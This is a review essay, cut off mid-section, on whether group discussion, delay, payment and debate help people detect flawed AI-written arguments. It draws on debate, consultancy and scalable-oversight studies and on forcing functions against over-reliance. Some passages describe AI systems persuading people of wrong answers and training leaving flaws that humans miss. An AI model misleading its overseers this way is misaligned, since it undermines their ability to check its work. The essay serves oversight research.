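# Do discussion, time, incentives and opposing arguments help people spot flawed AI arguments?

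## What it means to spot a flawed argument, and five views on what helps

Psychologists and AI safety researchers study how well people judge arguments that AI systems write. Most of these systems are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that learn from enormous amounts of text and can argue for nearly any position on request. People can check some of what the models write, as when a programmer runs the code or an accountant redoes a sum, but they can't check everything this way. For example, a model might write a fluent argument that an AI system which behaves well in every test will keep behaving well once it controls something important. No experiment available today would settle the question, and experts disagree about it, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the argument, perhaps because the system's release depends on it.

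Readers cannot judge an argument by its fluency, since a model can write smoothly for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. They also cannot count on being hard to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, including champion debaters, in text conversations about British policy. Researchers have tried to help readers by letting them discuss an argument in a group, making them wait before answering, paying them for being right, showing them the opposing case, or telling them that a machine wrote the text. An aid helps only if readers reject more of the flawed arguments and still accept the sound ones, which is hard to measure.

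### Sound arguments, and questions nobody can test

An argument is sound if its premises are true and either guarantee its conclusion or support it well. Otherwise, it is flawed. Logic textbooks call an argument sound only if its premises guarantee its conclusion, but arguments about ethics, policy or the future of AI rarely meet that standard, so the wider sense fits them better.

A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Every statement in "All mammals breathe air, whales breathe air, so whales are mammals" is true, but the argument is bad because birds breathe air too. This matters because many experiments on AI arguments never check whether anyone found the flaw. The experimenters pose a question with two possible answers, let an AI argue, and score whether the reader ends up with the right answer. A reader can do well by already knowing the answer, or by trusting an AI that is usually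 right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suspected that this had happened in an earlier experiment, where people chatting with a model did better than either people or the model alone. When they reanalysed its factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that some of the gain came from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model.

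Questions also differ in whether anyone can show that an answer is right. A problem is demonstrable when its right answer, once explained, can convince anyone who follows the explanation. For example, many people think 91 is a prime number until somebody points out that it is 7 times 13. A non-demonstrable problem may well have a right answer, but someone who explains it clearly can still fail to convince a sensible listener.

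Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, similarly distinguish "crisp" tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from "fuzzy" ones, where the criteria are unclear. They note that some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to write down the rule they used. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement makes systematic errors, and they think these include much of research.

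Conceptual research, which advances mainly by argument with no experiment or formal proof to check it, is full of such tasks. Philosophy is the obvious example, and much theoretical work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is another. Physicists have been badly wrong too, but they could use experiments to find their mistakes. In the nineteenth century they widely accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carried light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give the idea up, and Bowkis and colleagues use the episode to show how a field recovers from error.

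Spotting flawed arguments is also hard to study in experiments. To score readers, an experimenter has to know which arguments are flawed, and nobody knows that for the hardest conceptual questions. Researchers instead use logic puzzles, short stories, or facts that specialists know and the participants don't. In nearly every study on the subject, how far the results apply to philosophy is a judgement call.

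### Better judgement or just more suspicion

Suppose a reader judges 200 AI-written arguments, half of them sound, and accepts 80 of the sound ones and 60 of the flawed ones. An experimenter then warns the reader that AI systems often make mistakes and provides 200 new arguments, again half sound. This time the reader accepts 60 sound arguments and 40 flawed ones. That is 20 fewer flawed arguments but also 20 fewer sound ones, so counting only the flawed ones would overstate the warning's benefit.

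Signal detection theory, the study of telling a signal from background noise, gives a better way to score how well readers spot flawed arguments. It assumes that each argument gives the reader an impression of how strong it is. Sound arguments seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so those of sound and flawed arguments form two overlapping bell curves. The reader accepts every argument that seems stronger than some cutoff. Discrimination is the distance between the two curves, and the criterion is the position of the cutoff. A criterion shift moves the cutoff but not the curves, so the reader accepts more or fewer arguments of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

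The usual measure of discrimination is d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(share of sound arguments accepted) − z(share of flawed arguments accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 60% gives about 0.25, 80% gives about 0.84, and 40% gives about −0.25. A reader who accepts both kinds equally often has a d' of zero, whether they accept everything or almost nothing.

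| Reader | Sound accepted (of 100) | Flawed accepted (of 100) | d' | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80 | 60 | 0.59 | 120 |
| After the warning | 60 | 40 | 0.51 | 120 |
| With an aid that works | 80 | 40 | 1.09 | 140 |

The warned reader makes exactly as many right decisions as before, because she rejects twenty more flawed arguments and twenty more sound ones. Her d' falls from 0.59 to 0.51, but with 200 arguments, chance alone can easily move one reader's score by 0.2 in either direction. The reader with an aid that works also rejects twenty more flawed arguments, but no more sound ones, and her d' rises to about 1.1. Even that rise would be hard to tell from luck in a single person, which is why experiments need many readers.

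Suspicion can help or hurt. If four in five of the arguments were flawed, the warning would raise the reader's accuracy from 48% to 60%, but if four in five were sound, it would lower accuracy from 72% to 60%. How suspicious a reader should be therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, which is usually unknown for questions that can't be tested.

Real interventions produce this pattern. In the *Bad News* game, players learn the tricks of online misinformation by practising them, and early tests showed that players then believed false tweets less. The original test, however, had 18 false tweets and only three true ones. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, reran it with 353 students and more true tweets. Among players, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified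 Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reached the same conclusion by reanalysing five earlier studies. They avoided d' because it assumes the two bell curves are equally wide, and instead measured acceptance at many positions of the line.

The dispute has since grown. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation made people better at telling true items from false ones without making them more suspicious overall. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that this kind of training made people more suspicious overall and no better at telling true from false.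 All of this research concerns news items, which can be checked against facts. Both sides accept that an intervention has to be tested on true items as well as false ones.

The way a recommendation is presented can also change how readily reviewers reject it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied only how detailed the attached account of "checks performed" was. The models caught nearly every error throughout, but longer accounts made some of them more suspicious, rather than lulling them as feared. The share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer, while the two strongest models barely changed. Because the reviewers were AI models and always had the evidence against each bad recommendation in front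 of them, the result doesn't show how people handle a well-hidden flaw.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to how people use AI advice, drawing on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on subjects such as skin lesions, hotel reviews and news headlines. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of roughly 0.43, which is low, and participants also set a very high threshold for switching. In the hotel review task, which was to spot fakes, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people could have gained a good deal by accepting more of its advice.

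Fewer studies score arguments themselves in this way. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, found that people were better at telling good political arguments from bad ones when they held stronger beliefs about them, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Another analysis of the same ratings gave a different result, so the finding is tentative.

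### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Experiments on AI arguments mostly use one of three set-ups, and their results are easy to misread without knowing which.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, hoping that each debater would expose the other's mistakes and that honesty would become the winning strategy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the debaters exchange arguments for three rounds before the judge decides.

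In consultancy, experimenters assign an answer to a single AI, which tries to convince the judge that the answer is correct. The judge can question the AI, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and then decides whether to believe it. In most experiments, the assigned answer is wrong half the time.

In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it chooses, so it is usually right. Kenton and colleagues' consultant chose the correct answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The name comes from Fabien Roger, who used it in 2024 for a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues, and later Recchia and colleagues, use it more loosely, for consultants without that training.

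The difference affects how impressive a result is. A judge who believes whatever the AI argues scores 50% under consultancy and 71% to 88% under open consultancy, with a d' of zero in both. Beating consultancy is therefore a fairly low bar, as Kenton and colleagues concede. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use, where someone asks a model a question and gets its own answer with reasons. The danger there is over-reliance, which means adopting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues' judges, which were weaker AI models, were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

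### Five views on what helps

**Arguing together.** The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that people reason best when they argue with each other, because they hold other people's reasons to a higher standard than their own. This argumentative theory of reasoning suggests that deliberation, in which readers exchange reasons before they judge, would help.

**Time and motive.** Other psychologists, including Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, think most readers could see the problem if they stopped to think. This view suggests giving people more time or paying them. Payment has some support: in the pooled analysis of 30 misinformation experiments, it made people better at telling true from false information, while reminders to be accurate had no effect. The benefit of extra time is less certain. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, a government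 research body, still lists as an open question whether extra time to reflect helps or hurts people who rate AI outputs.

**The opposing case.** Irving and other advocates of debate think people miss flaws because they hear only one side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support. People judging claims about little-known science and technology were right 41.3% of the time before reading an AI debate and 57.6% of the time after it, while consultancy produced no gain.

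**Separate votes.** One view, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, is that judges should answer separately and have their answers combined by a rule such as majority. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out, whereas in conversation one person's mistake can spread to the rest. Berger and colleagues argue for such independence between people and AI. The most accurate group method that Carro and colleagues tried with human judges was a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting does not correct correlated errors, which judges make together because they share a bias or a source.

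**Ability.** The most pessimistic view is that readers lack the knowledge or skill to see the flaw, and that none of these aids supplies it. Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for the simple aids they tested, although showing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In their second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in those answers even when they were false. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, call human judgement "fundamentally limited" on the hardest research questions. They expect flaws in AI-written research to be harder to find than flaws in human work, partly because training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that people fail to notice.

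## The view that people reason better by arguing with each other

Psychologists have usually assumed that reasoning exists to help individuals think better, by checking their intuitions and correcting the bad ones. Mercier and Sperber doubt this in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), because people who reason alone about a mistaken hunch tend to justify it. They propose that reasoning evolved for argument, so that people could persuade others with reasons and judge the reasons others gave them.

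Listeners need information from other people, who sometimes lie or make mistakes, so they have to decide whom to trust. A speaker can persuade a listener who doesn't trust them by starting from things the listener already accepts. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. She may ignore Martin if he just tells her to take line B, but she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A wasn't working that morning.

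If reasoning evolved for arguing with others, people should behave differently when they produce arguments than when they judge them. Producers should be biased, because listing reasons against their own view wouldn't help them persuade a listener. Mercier and Sperber call this myside bias. They avoid the more common term "confirmation bias" because, as Michel and Peters (2020) explain, people don't try to confirm every idea they come across, and struggle to find counterarguments only to their own opinions. Producers should also be lazy, because anticipating every objection takes more work than offering a rough argument and answering the objections that actually come.

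People judging others' arguments should be more demanding, since a bad argument could mislead them. But they also lose out if they reject good arguments, so they should accept a strong one even when they dislike its conclusion or its author.

This makes discussion a division of labour. Each person puts the case for their own side, and the people who disagree look for the holes in it. Mercier sorts the possible situations by how much dialogue and how much conflict of opinion they involve:

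| Situation | Little conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | People find reasons for what they already believe and accept weak ones | People drift to whichever side they can most easily find reasons for |
| Reading an argument without being able to reply | An inconclusive argument meets a firm opinion; readers invent objections that nobody answers, and may end up surer than before | A strong argument, or one that meets a weakly held opinion, changes the reader's mind |
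| Discussing with others | Reasons for the shared opinion pile up unexamined, and people may become more extreme | The best-defended opinion, usually the best one available, tends to prevail |

Mercier expects groups to reason better than individuals when their members really disagree, as long as they also share some incentive, even if it's only that everyone would be better off with accurate beliefs. People without a shared incentive, such as a salesman and a customer, can argue at length and learn little.

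### Four cards

The most famous evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. An experimenter lays out four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter says that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether this rule is true?

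The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Most people choose E and 4, or just E. But nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, because the rule doesn't require cards with even numbers to have vowels. People seem to choose the cards that the rule mentions, and when they stop to reason, they mostly justify that choice. Only about 10% of people who work alone get the answer right.

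In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 undergraduates, 32 of them working alone and the rest in 20 groups of five or six. About 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups.

Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", meaning that one group member who understands the problem is enough to persuade the rest. This happens in the Wason task because the correct answer can be demonstrated. Once somebody points out that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, it's hard to keep denying that the 7 matters.

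Truth wins may not fully explain the groups' success. If 9% of people can solve the task alone, only about 41% of groups that size would contain a solver, yet 75% of the groups succeeded. The 9% may have been unluckily low, since it was just three people out of 32. Other studies put the individual rate at up to 20%, which would mean about 71% of the groups contained a solver. Some groups may also have assembled the answer from members who each had part of it. DeliData, a collection of 500 online group chats about the Wason task published by Georgi Karadzhov, Tom Stafford and Andreas Vlachos, suggests that this happens often. In 43.8% of the groups that finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it.

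The psychologist Mike Oaksford and his colleagues suggested that the groups might succeed because members defer to whoever seems smartest, or because people try harder in company. Mercier and Sperber reply that transcripts show most members changing their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong. Members would also find it hard to know whom to defer to, since general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the task. As for effort, decades of research have found that groups usually achieve less than their members' abilities would allow.

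Mercier reports that when researchers asked psychologists of reasoning to predict how well individuals and small groups would do on a logic problem, even these specialists underestimated how much discussion would help.

### Good arguments or confident speakers

Groups might also follow their most confident member, who is often right, and there is good evidence that this happens. In a 1997 study of pairs solving easy maths problems, Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek found that seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong adopted the wrong answer.

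Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), tried to separate the two explanations. In one experiment they removed the speaker and gave 215 people online this problem: Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't married, Paul, who is, is looking at her.

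Each participant then read one short printed argument against their own answer, taken from an earlier participant. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one, and 62 of those could explain why it was right. None of the 19 people who had understood the problem switched to the wrong answer. People who were very sure of the wrong answer were about as likely to switch as people who weren't.

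In a follow-up, the researchers changed the question so that "cannot be determined" became the right answer, and reused the arguments. The previously sound argument was now flawed, although it read just as well. Only one of 26 people was persuaded by it.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the right answer was now also the one people find obvious. In all of these experiments, the people who read a flawed argument against their own answer had already solved the problem, but most readers who need help with AI arguments haven't. When the researchers showed both the sound and the flawed argument to 50 people who had started with the wrong answer, 29 kept that answer.

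In another experiment, 98 Swiss students solved the same problem alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. The analysis covered 11 groups in which at least one member had started with the right answer, and all 11 adopted it. In five of these, a single member persuaded peers who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the groups, the most confident member was someone other than the student with the right answer.

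The researchers excluded one group in which a member with the right answer lost the argument. The group had understood the logic but rejected the premise that everyone is either married or not married, since a widower might not fit clearly in either category. Disputes over premises are rare in logic puzzles but common in philosophy.

The pattern also weakened when the researchers tested 10-year-olds in France. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a member who knew the right answer adopted it. On the third, which was about a stamp collector's trades, only eight of 13 did, and groups often went along with their most confident child. The children with the right answer had good reasons for it, since they had simply added and subtracted the sums in turn. An earlier study found the same result among adults working in pairs on a similar problem. People can reject a correct argument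 that is easy to follow in favor of a wrong answer that feels obvious, if someone states the wrong answer confidently enough.

### Rejecting your own argument when it seems to be someone else's

The experiments on groups don't show directly that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Arguments from different people differ in quality, so a fair comparison needs people to judge the same argument both as their own and as someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to do this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*.

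The researchers gave people five short logic problems and asked them to choose an answer to each and explain it. Participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented participants' own answer and explanation as the other person's, and told them they had given a different answer.

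About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the swap. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment (237 participants) and 58% did in the second (174 participants). In the second experiment, they rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often (69%) than their arguments for right ones (43%).

The second experiment also recorded how people treated arguments they knew were their own. They gave a quick answer, then wrote a justification for it and could change their answer. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, these same participants kept 76% of their right answers and 80% of their wrong ones. When they thought the arguments were someone else's, they became stricter overall (a criterion shift), but their d', which measures how well they told good arguments from bad, also rose from slightly below zero to about 0.7.

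Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* is more sceptical, suggesting that the people who missed the swap may not have been paying much attention. They did do worse on the problems. In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the right answer said they had noticed the swap, compared with 30% of those with the wrong answer. The finding therefore comes mostly from weaker reasoners, and the effect might be different among stronger ones. Still, inattention alone doesn't explain why people rejected more of their bad arguments than of their good ones. Practice doesn't explain it either, because these participants did no better the second time they saw the problem than the first. The second experiment reproduced the main result of the first, but the same team ran both, and there seems to be no independent replication.

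### How an unpopular right answer spreads

In a group of five, everyone can argue with everyone else, but in larger communities they can't, so a sound argument has to pass from person to person. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) studied this in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, using the marriage problem and another puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

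They put 226 psychology students into 12 groups of about 19. Students in half of the groups could talk to their neighbours, while the rest could only look at their neighbours' written answers. Discussion quickly spread the right answers, even in groups where only two or three students had them at first. In one discussion group, nobody had the right answer at the start or at the end. Looking at written answers without discussion had almost no effect. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), by Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, has a finding that fits this result. It found that people who know only what someone else thinks give more weight to their own opinion.

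Next, they passed written arguments along chains of strangers. Each person read an argument by someone from the previous round, and those who changed their minds wrote a new argument for the next round. After eight rounds the arguments were as persuasive as at the start. Even people who had read only a fragment of an argument usually wrote out a complete one once they had accepted the answer, so they had evidently understood the point and rebuilt the argument rather than copied it.

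When the researchers told people that 45 of 50 previous participants had given a particular answer, without any reasons, nobody changed their mind. When the researchers announced the right answer without an argument, 39% of the people who had been wrong accepted it, and 78% did when the researchers also gave the argument. But only about a third of those who accepted the answer without the argument could explain it, and nobody cited the researchers when asked to justify it. The researchers never endorsed a wrong answer, so we can't tell from this experiment how many people would have accepted one.

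Claidière and colleagues also modelled what would happen over many generations. Suppose that 10% of people find the right argument alone, and that everyone else reads N arguments by members of the previous generation. If at least one of these is correct, the reader accepts it and can pass it on with probability T. If a share p of one generation has the right argument, the share in the next is

p′ = 0.1 + 0.9 × T × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

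If T is 0.5, which is higher than the 33% they measured for complete arguments in one of their experiments, the share settles at about 18% with one argument per reader and about 53% with four. It cannot pass 55%, because half of the people who need convincing never follow the arguments. Hearing several people therefore matters a great deal, even when each argument is no better than the last.

However, the researchers assumed that nobody with the right argument ever gives it up for a wrong one. Almost nobody did in their experiments, but the assumption may not hold for a fluent AI argument on a question where even a careful reader can be in doubt.

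### Objections, and what Mercier and Sperber reply

In *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci (2020) objects to the evolutionary part of the theory. Mercier and Sperber treat myside bias as a sign that reasoning evolved for persuasion. That inference only works if getting other people to believe whatever you already believe is an advantage. Dogramaci thinks they never properly argue for this assumption, and he argues that it's false.

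Mercier and Sperber tried to avoid telling an evolutionary just-so story by deriving predictions that experiments could refute. But they conceded that people's skill at arguing could also fit other theories of what reasoning is for. Why reasoning evolved matters less to someone who wants to catch flawed arguments, because groups could beat individuals even if reasoning evolved for some other purpose.

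The evidence that people are also biased when they judge other people's arguments is more damaging. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* lists a series of studies in which people rated everyday arguments more highly when they agreed with the conclusions. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes two experiments in which participants rated the quality of arguments. Whether an argument fitted the participant's beliefs affected the ratings roughly three times as much as how good it was. The result was the same when participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs.

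Mercier replies that readers are entitled to use what they already know when deciding whether to accept a conclusion, so someone can judge an argument fairly and still not be persuaded. He also thinks that readers judge arguments fairly at first, but then think of objections that nobody is there to answer. He points out that people change their minds much more often in discussion, where somebody can answer their objections.

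These replies are weaker against experiments that asked people to rate the argument rather than its conclusion. It's also hard to observe a fair first judgement if later objections override it. Mercier himself listed as an open question whether prior beliefs bias people's evaluation of an argument at the moment they read it.

Another worry is that people judge the speaker instead of the argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) accept that a speaker's status affects how much effort listeners put into understanding an argument. They deny that it affects how listeners judge the argument once they have made that effort, just as a competent audience will accept a valid proof from a scoundrel. Mercier and other colleagues tested this by giving people equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source didn't seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments.

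### From puzzles to AI arguments

The theory implies that people should scrutinize an AI's argument more closely than their own, because it comes from someone else. But this scrutiny depends on their disagreeing with the conclusion. Trouche and colleagues note that people who agree with a conclusion accept more of the arguments for it and are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Someone who asks a chatbot for reasons to believe what they already suspect will probably treat those reasons much as they treat their own.

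People also often read AI arguments without any chance to object. Just reading a complete proof a few sentences long changed the minds of 39% to 49% of people who had the marriage problem wrong, but a group member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others.

A reader can question a chatbot, which makes the exchange look more like a dialogue. But it may not be the kind Mercier has in mind, because the reader and the chatbot may not share an aim. An AI consultant, for example, defends its assigned answer even when that answer is wrong. Discussion makes people easier to persuade, including of false claims.

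It would be more promising for several people to read the same AI argument and then discuss it, because they would share an aim and could answer each other's objections. They would still need somebody to disagree, though. If the argument fooled them all, they would be like the group of students in which nobody had the right answer, and discussion would give them more reasons to believe it.

A reader who spots the flaw must still be able to show it to the others, and this is where the puzzles differ most from conceptual research. Trouche and colleagues describe several cases in which the correct answer didn't win. On certain probability problems that experts had disagreed about for years, arguments for the textbook answer were no more convincing than arguments for its rival. In another study, 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. The problem turned on the difference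 between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, which they hadn't learned, so the arguments for the wrong answer sounded better. Trouche and colleagues think these cases tell us little about whether people can recognise good arguments, since the participants lacked the concepts they needed. That's a fair defence of human reasoning, but people judging arguments about advanced AI may be in the same position, because the right concepts may not exist yet.

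Some flaws are also hard to demonstrate because the argument looks valid. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* gives the example of circular arguments, which assume their own conclusion. The conclusion does follow from the premises, because it restates one of them. A reader who notices this has to persuade the others, who may reasonably disagree, that two differently worded sentences make the same claim.

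Discussion still seems to help on less clear-cut questions, but not as much. Mercier collected results for groups that tried to detect lies, forecast economic and political events, solve biology problems, diagnose patients and decide legal cases. The groups did better than individuals on all five, though at best by around 30%, whereas on logic and maths problems groups have done two or three times as well. The answers to these five kinds of question usually become known eventually, which isn't true of many conceptual questions. Science gives some reason to hope that discussion helps with those too. Mercier (2013) argues that evidence from the history and psychology of science supports the theory, and scientists have often accepted strange ideas once they heard good arguments for them, though they could usually check those ideas against experiments or proofs.

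Moshman and Geil, Trouche and colleagues, and Claidière and colleagues all asked groups to solve puzzles, but none of them gave a group a mixture of sound and flawed arguments and counted how many of each it accepted. A group that is good at finding the right answer may also be good at judging arguments, but a clever objection could lead it to reject a sound one. With a logic puzzle, somebody can usually show that the objection fails. If nobody can do so on an open question, the group would become more suspicious without becoming more accurate.

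## The view that readers need to slow down: forced reflection and delay

People often read AI arguments alone, with nobody to point out the flaws. Many psychologists think readers could find a good share of the flaws themselves, because they go wrong mainly by answering too soon. A fluent argument quickly feels right, and most people act on that feeling without checking it. If something made them look again, they would often see the problem.

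The bat-and-ball puzzle shows why slowing down might help. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Nearly any adult could catch the mistake by doing that sum, but people who get the puzzle wrong don't do it.

Dual-process accounts explain this by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. Intuition, or System 1, is fast and automatic and relies on cues such as familiarity. Reflection, or System 2, is slower and can overrule intuition, but it takes effort, which people dislike, so they often skip it. Pennycook and Rand apply this to false news and think people who believe a false headline mostly haven't thought about it.

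The law professor Dan Kahan and others think instead that people use reflection to protect their political identity, so thinking harder makes them more partisan. Each side could cite correlations. Reflective people are better at telling true headlines from false ones, but people who are good with numbers are more politically divided over climate change and gun control.

### Two looks at the same headline

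Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested the two views with the two-response method, in which people answer the same question quickly and then slowly. Participants judged whether each of 16 political headlines described something that had really happened. They had seven seconds to give their first answer while also remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little chance to reflect. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked to answer again.

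On the second look, the odds that a participant believed a false headline fell by about a third, while belief in true headlines barely changed, so participants got better at telling the two apart. They favoured headlines that suited their politics by the same amount on both looks, which counts against Kahan's view.

Giving a rushed first answer also made people's later judgments worse. In a separate test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, participants who gave a hurried answer and then reconsidered it were worse at telling true from false than participants who answered only once, at their own pace. The same happened in the main experiment with headlines that went against the participant's politics.

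*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) used signal detection theory to analyse how 760 Americans judged 16 true and 16 false headlines. Half of the participants had only six seconds per headline. Accuracy was 69.6% with the time limit and 72.7% without it. The time limit reduced discrimination from 1.44 to 1.17, on a measure equivalent to d', but hardly changed the criterion, which measures the tendency to favour one answer over the other.

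Both experiments show that rushing people hurts their judgment, but neither made anyone take longer than they wanted to. In Sultan and colleagues' pilot study, people with no time limit typically spent about seven seconds on a headline. Advocates of slowing down also need to show that people who already read at their own pace would do better if they were made to take longer.

### Four devices that force a second look

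For years, some hospitals have had doctors use checklists or pause for a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis, because many diagnostic errors come from bias or from putting information together badly rather than from missing knowledge. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to decisions made with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely weigh each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general opinion of how good the AI is and follow it. People may even treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, they thought.

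Making people wait for the AI's answer should stop them from adopting it before they have thought for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues showed participants a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing an image. They hoped participants would form a guess in the meantime and check the AI's explanation against it.

Answering first works against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Participants chose an answer without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. If the suggestion differed from their own answer, they might want to know why.

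Another method is to hide the AI's suggestion and explanation until the participant clicks a button. People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, and they may read an explanation more carefully if they requested it. This is a mild intervention, since participants can click every time.

Readers can also write down a reason for their answer, or a reason why the AI might be wrong. This should weaken their feeling that they understand something they have only read about. What they write seems to matter. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Philip Fernbach and others, in which people who had to explain step by step how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and less extreme in their views on it. Listing reasons for their position didn't have the same effect.

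Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three devices on 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was right on three-quarters of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, some were given one of the forcing devices, and some had no AI. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient to remove.

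| | No AI | AI, shown immediately | AI with a forcing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing devices reduced over-reliance but didn't make people more accurate overall, so participants must have done worse on the questions where the AI was right. The averages imply that agreement with its right suggestions fell from about 72% to about 67%. If so, people's ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones (d') rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, and they also became more reluctant to accept the AI's suggestions, right or wrong. That is a real but small improvement, and it rests on a rough calculation. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with a forcing device still did much worse than people with no AI.

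The three devices did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do better with the designs they trusted and liked less, which could discourage anyone from building those designs into a product. The AI's mistakes were also easy to see, because it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate on the plate and participants only had to look at the picture.

There is less evidence that writing down reasons the AI might be wrong helps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says earlier research showed that people rely less on a wrong AI when they have to consider why it might be wrong. But the experiment it cites seems to be the one by Buçinca and colleagues, which didn't ask people to do this.

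### More time with a chatbot

Those participants saw short suggestions from a simulated AI. More recent experiments use chatbots, and their results are less encouraging for delay on its own.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem and let them consult a chatbot if they wanted. They had secretly set the chatbot to give right answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others. In one experiment with 485 people, about half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no time limit.

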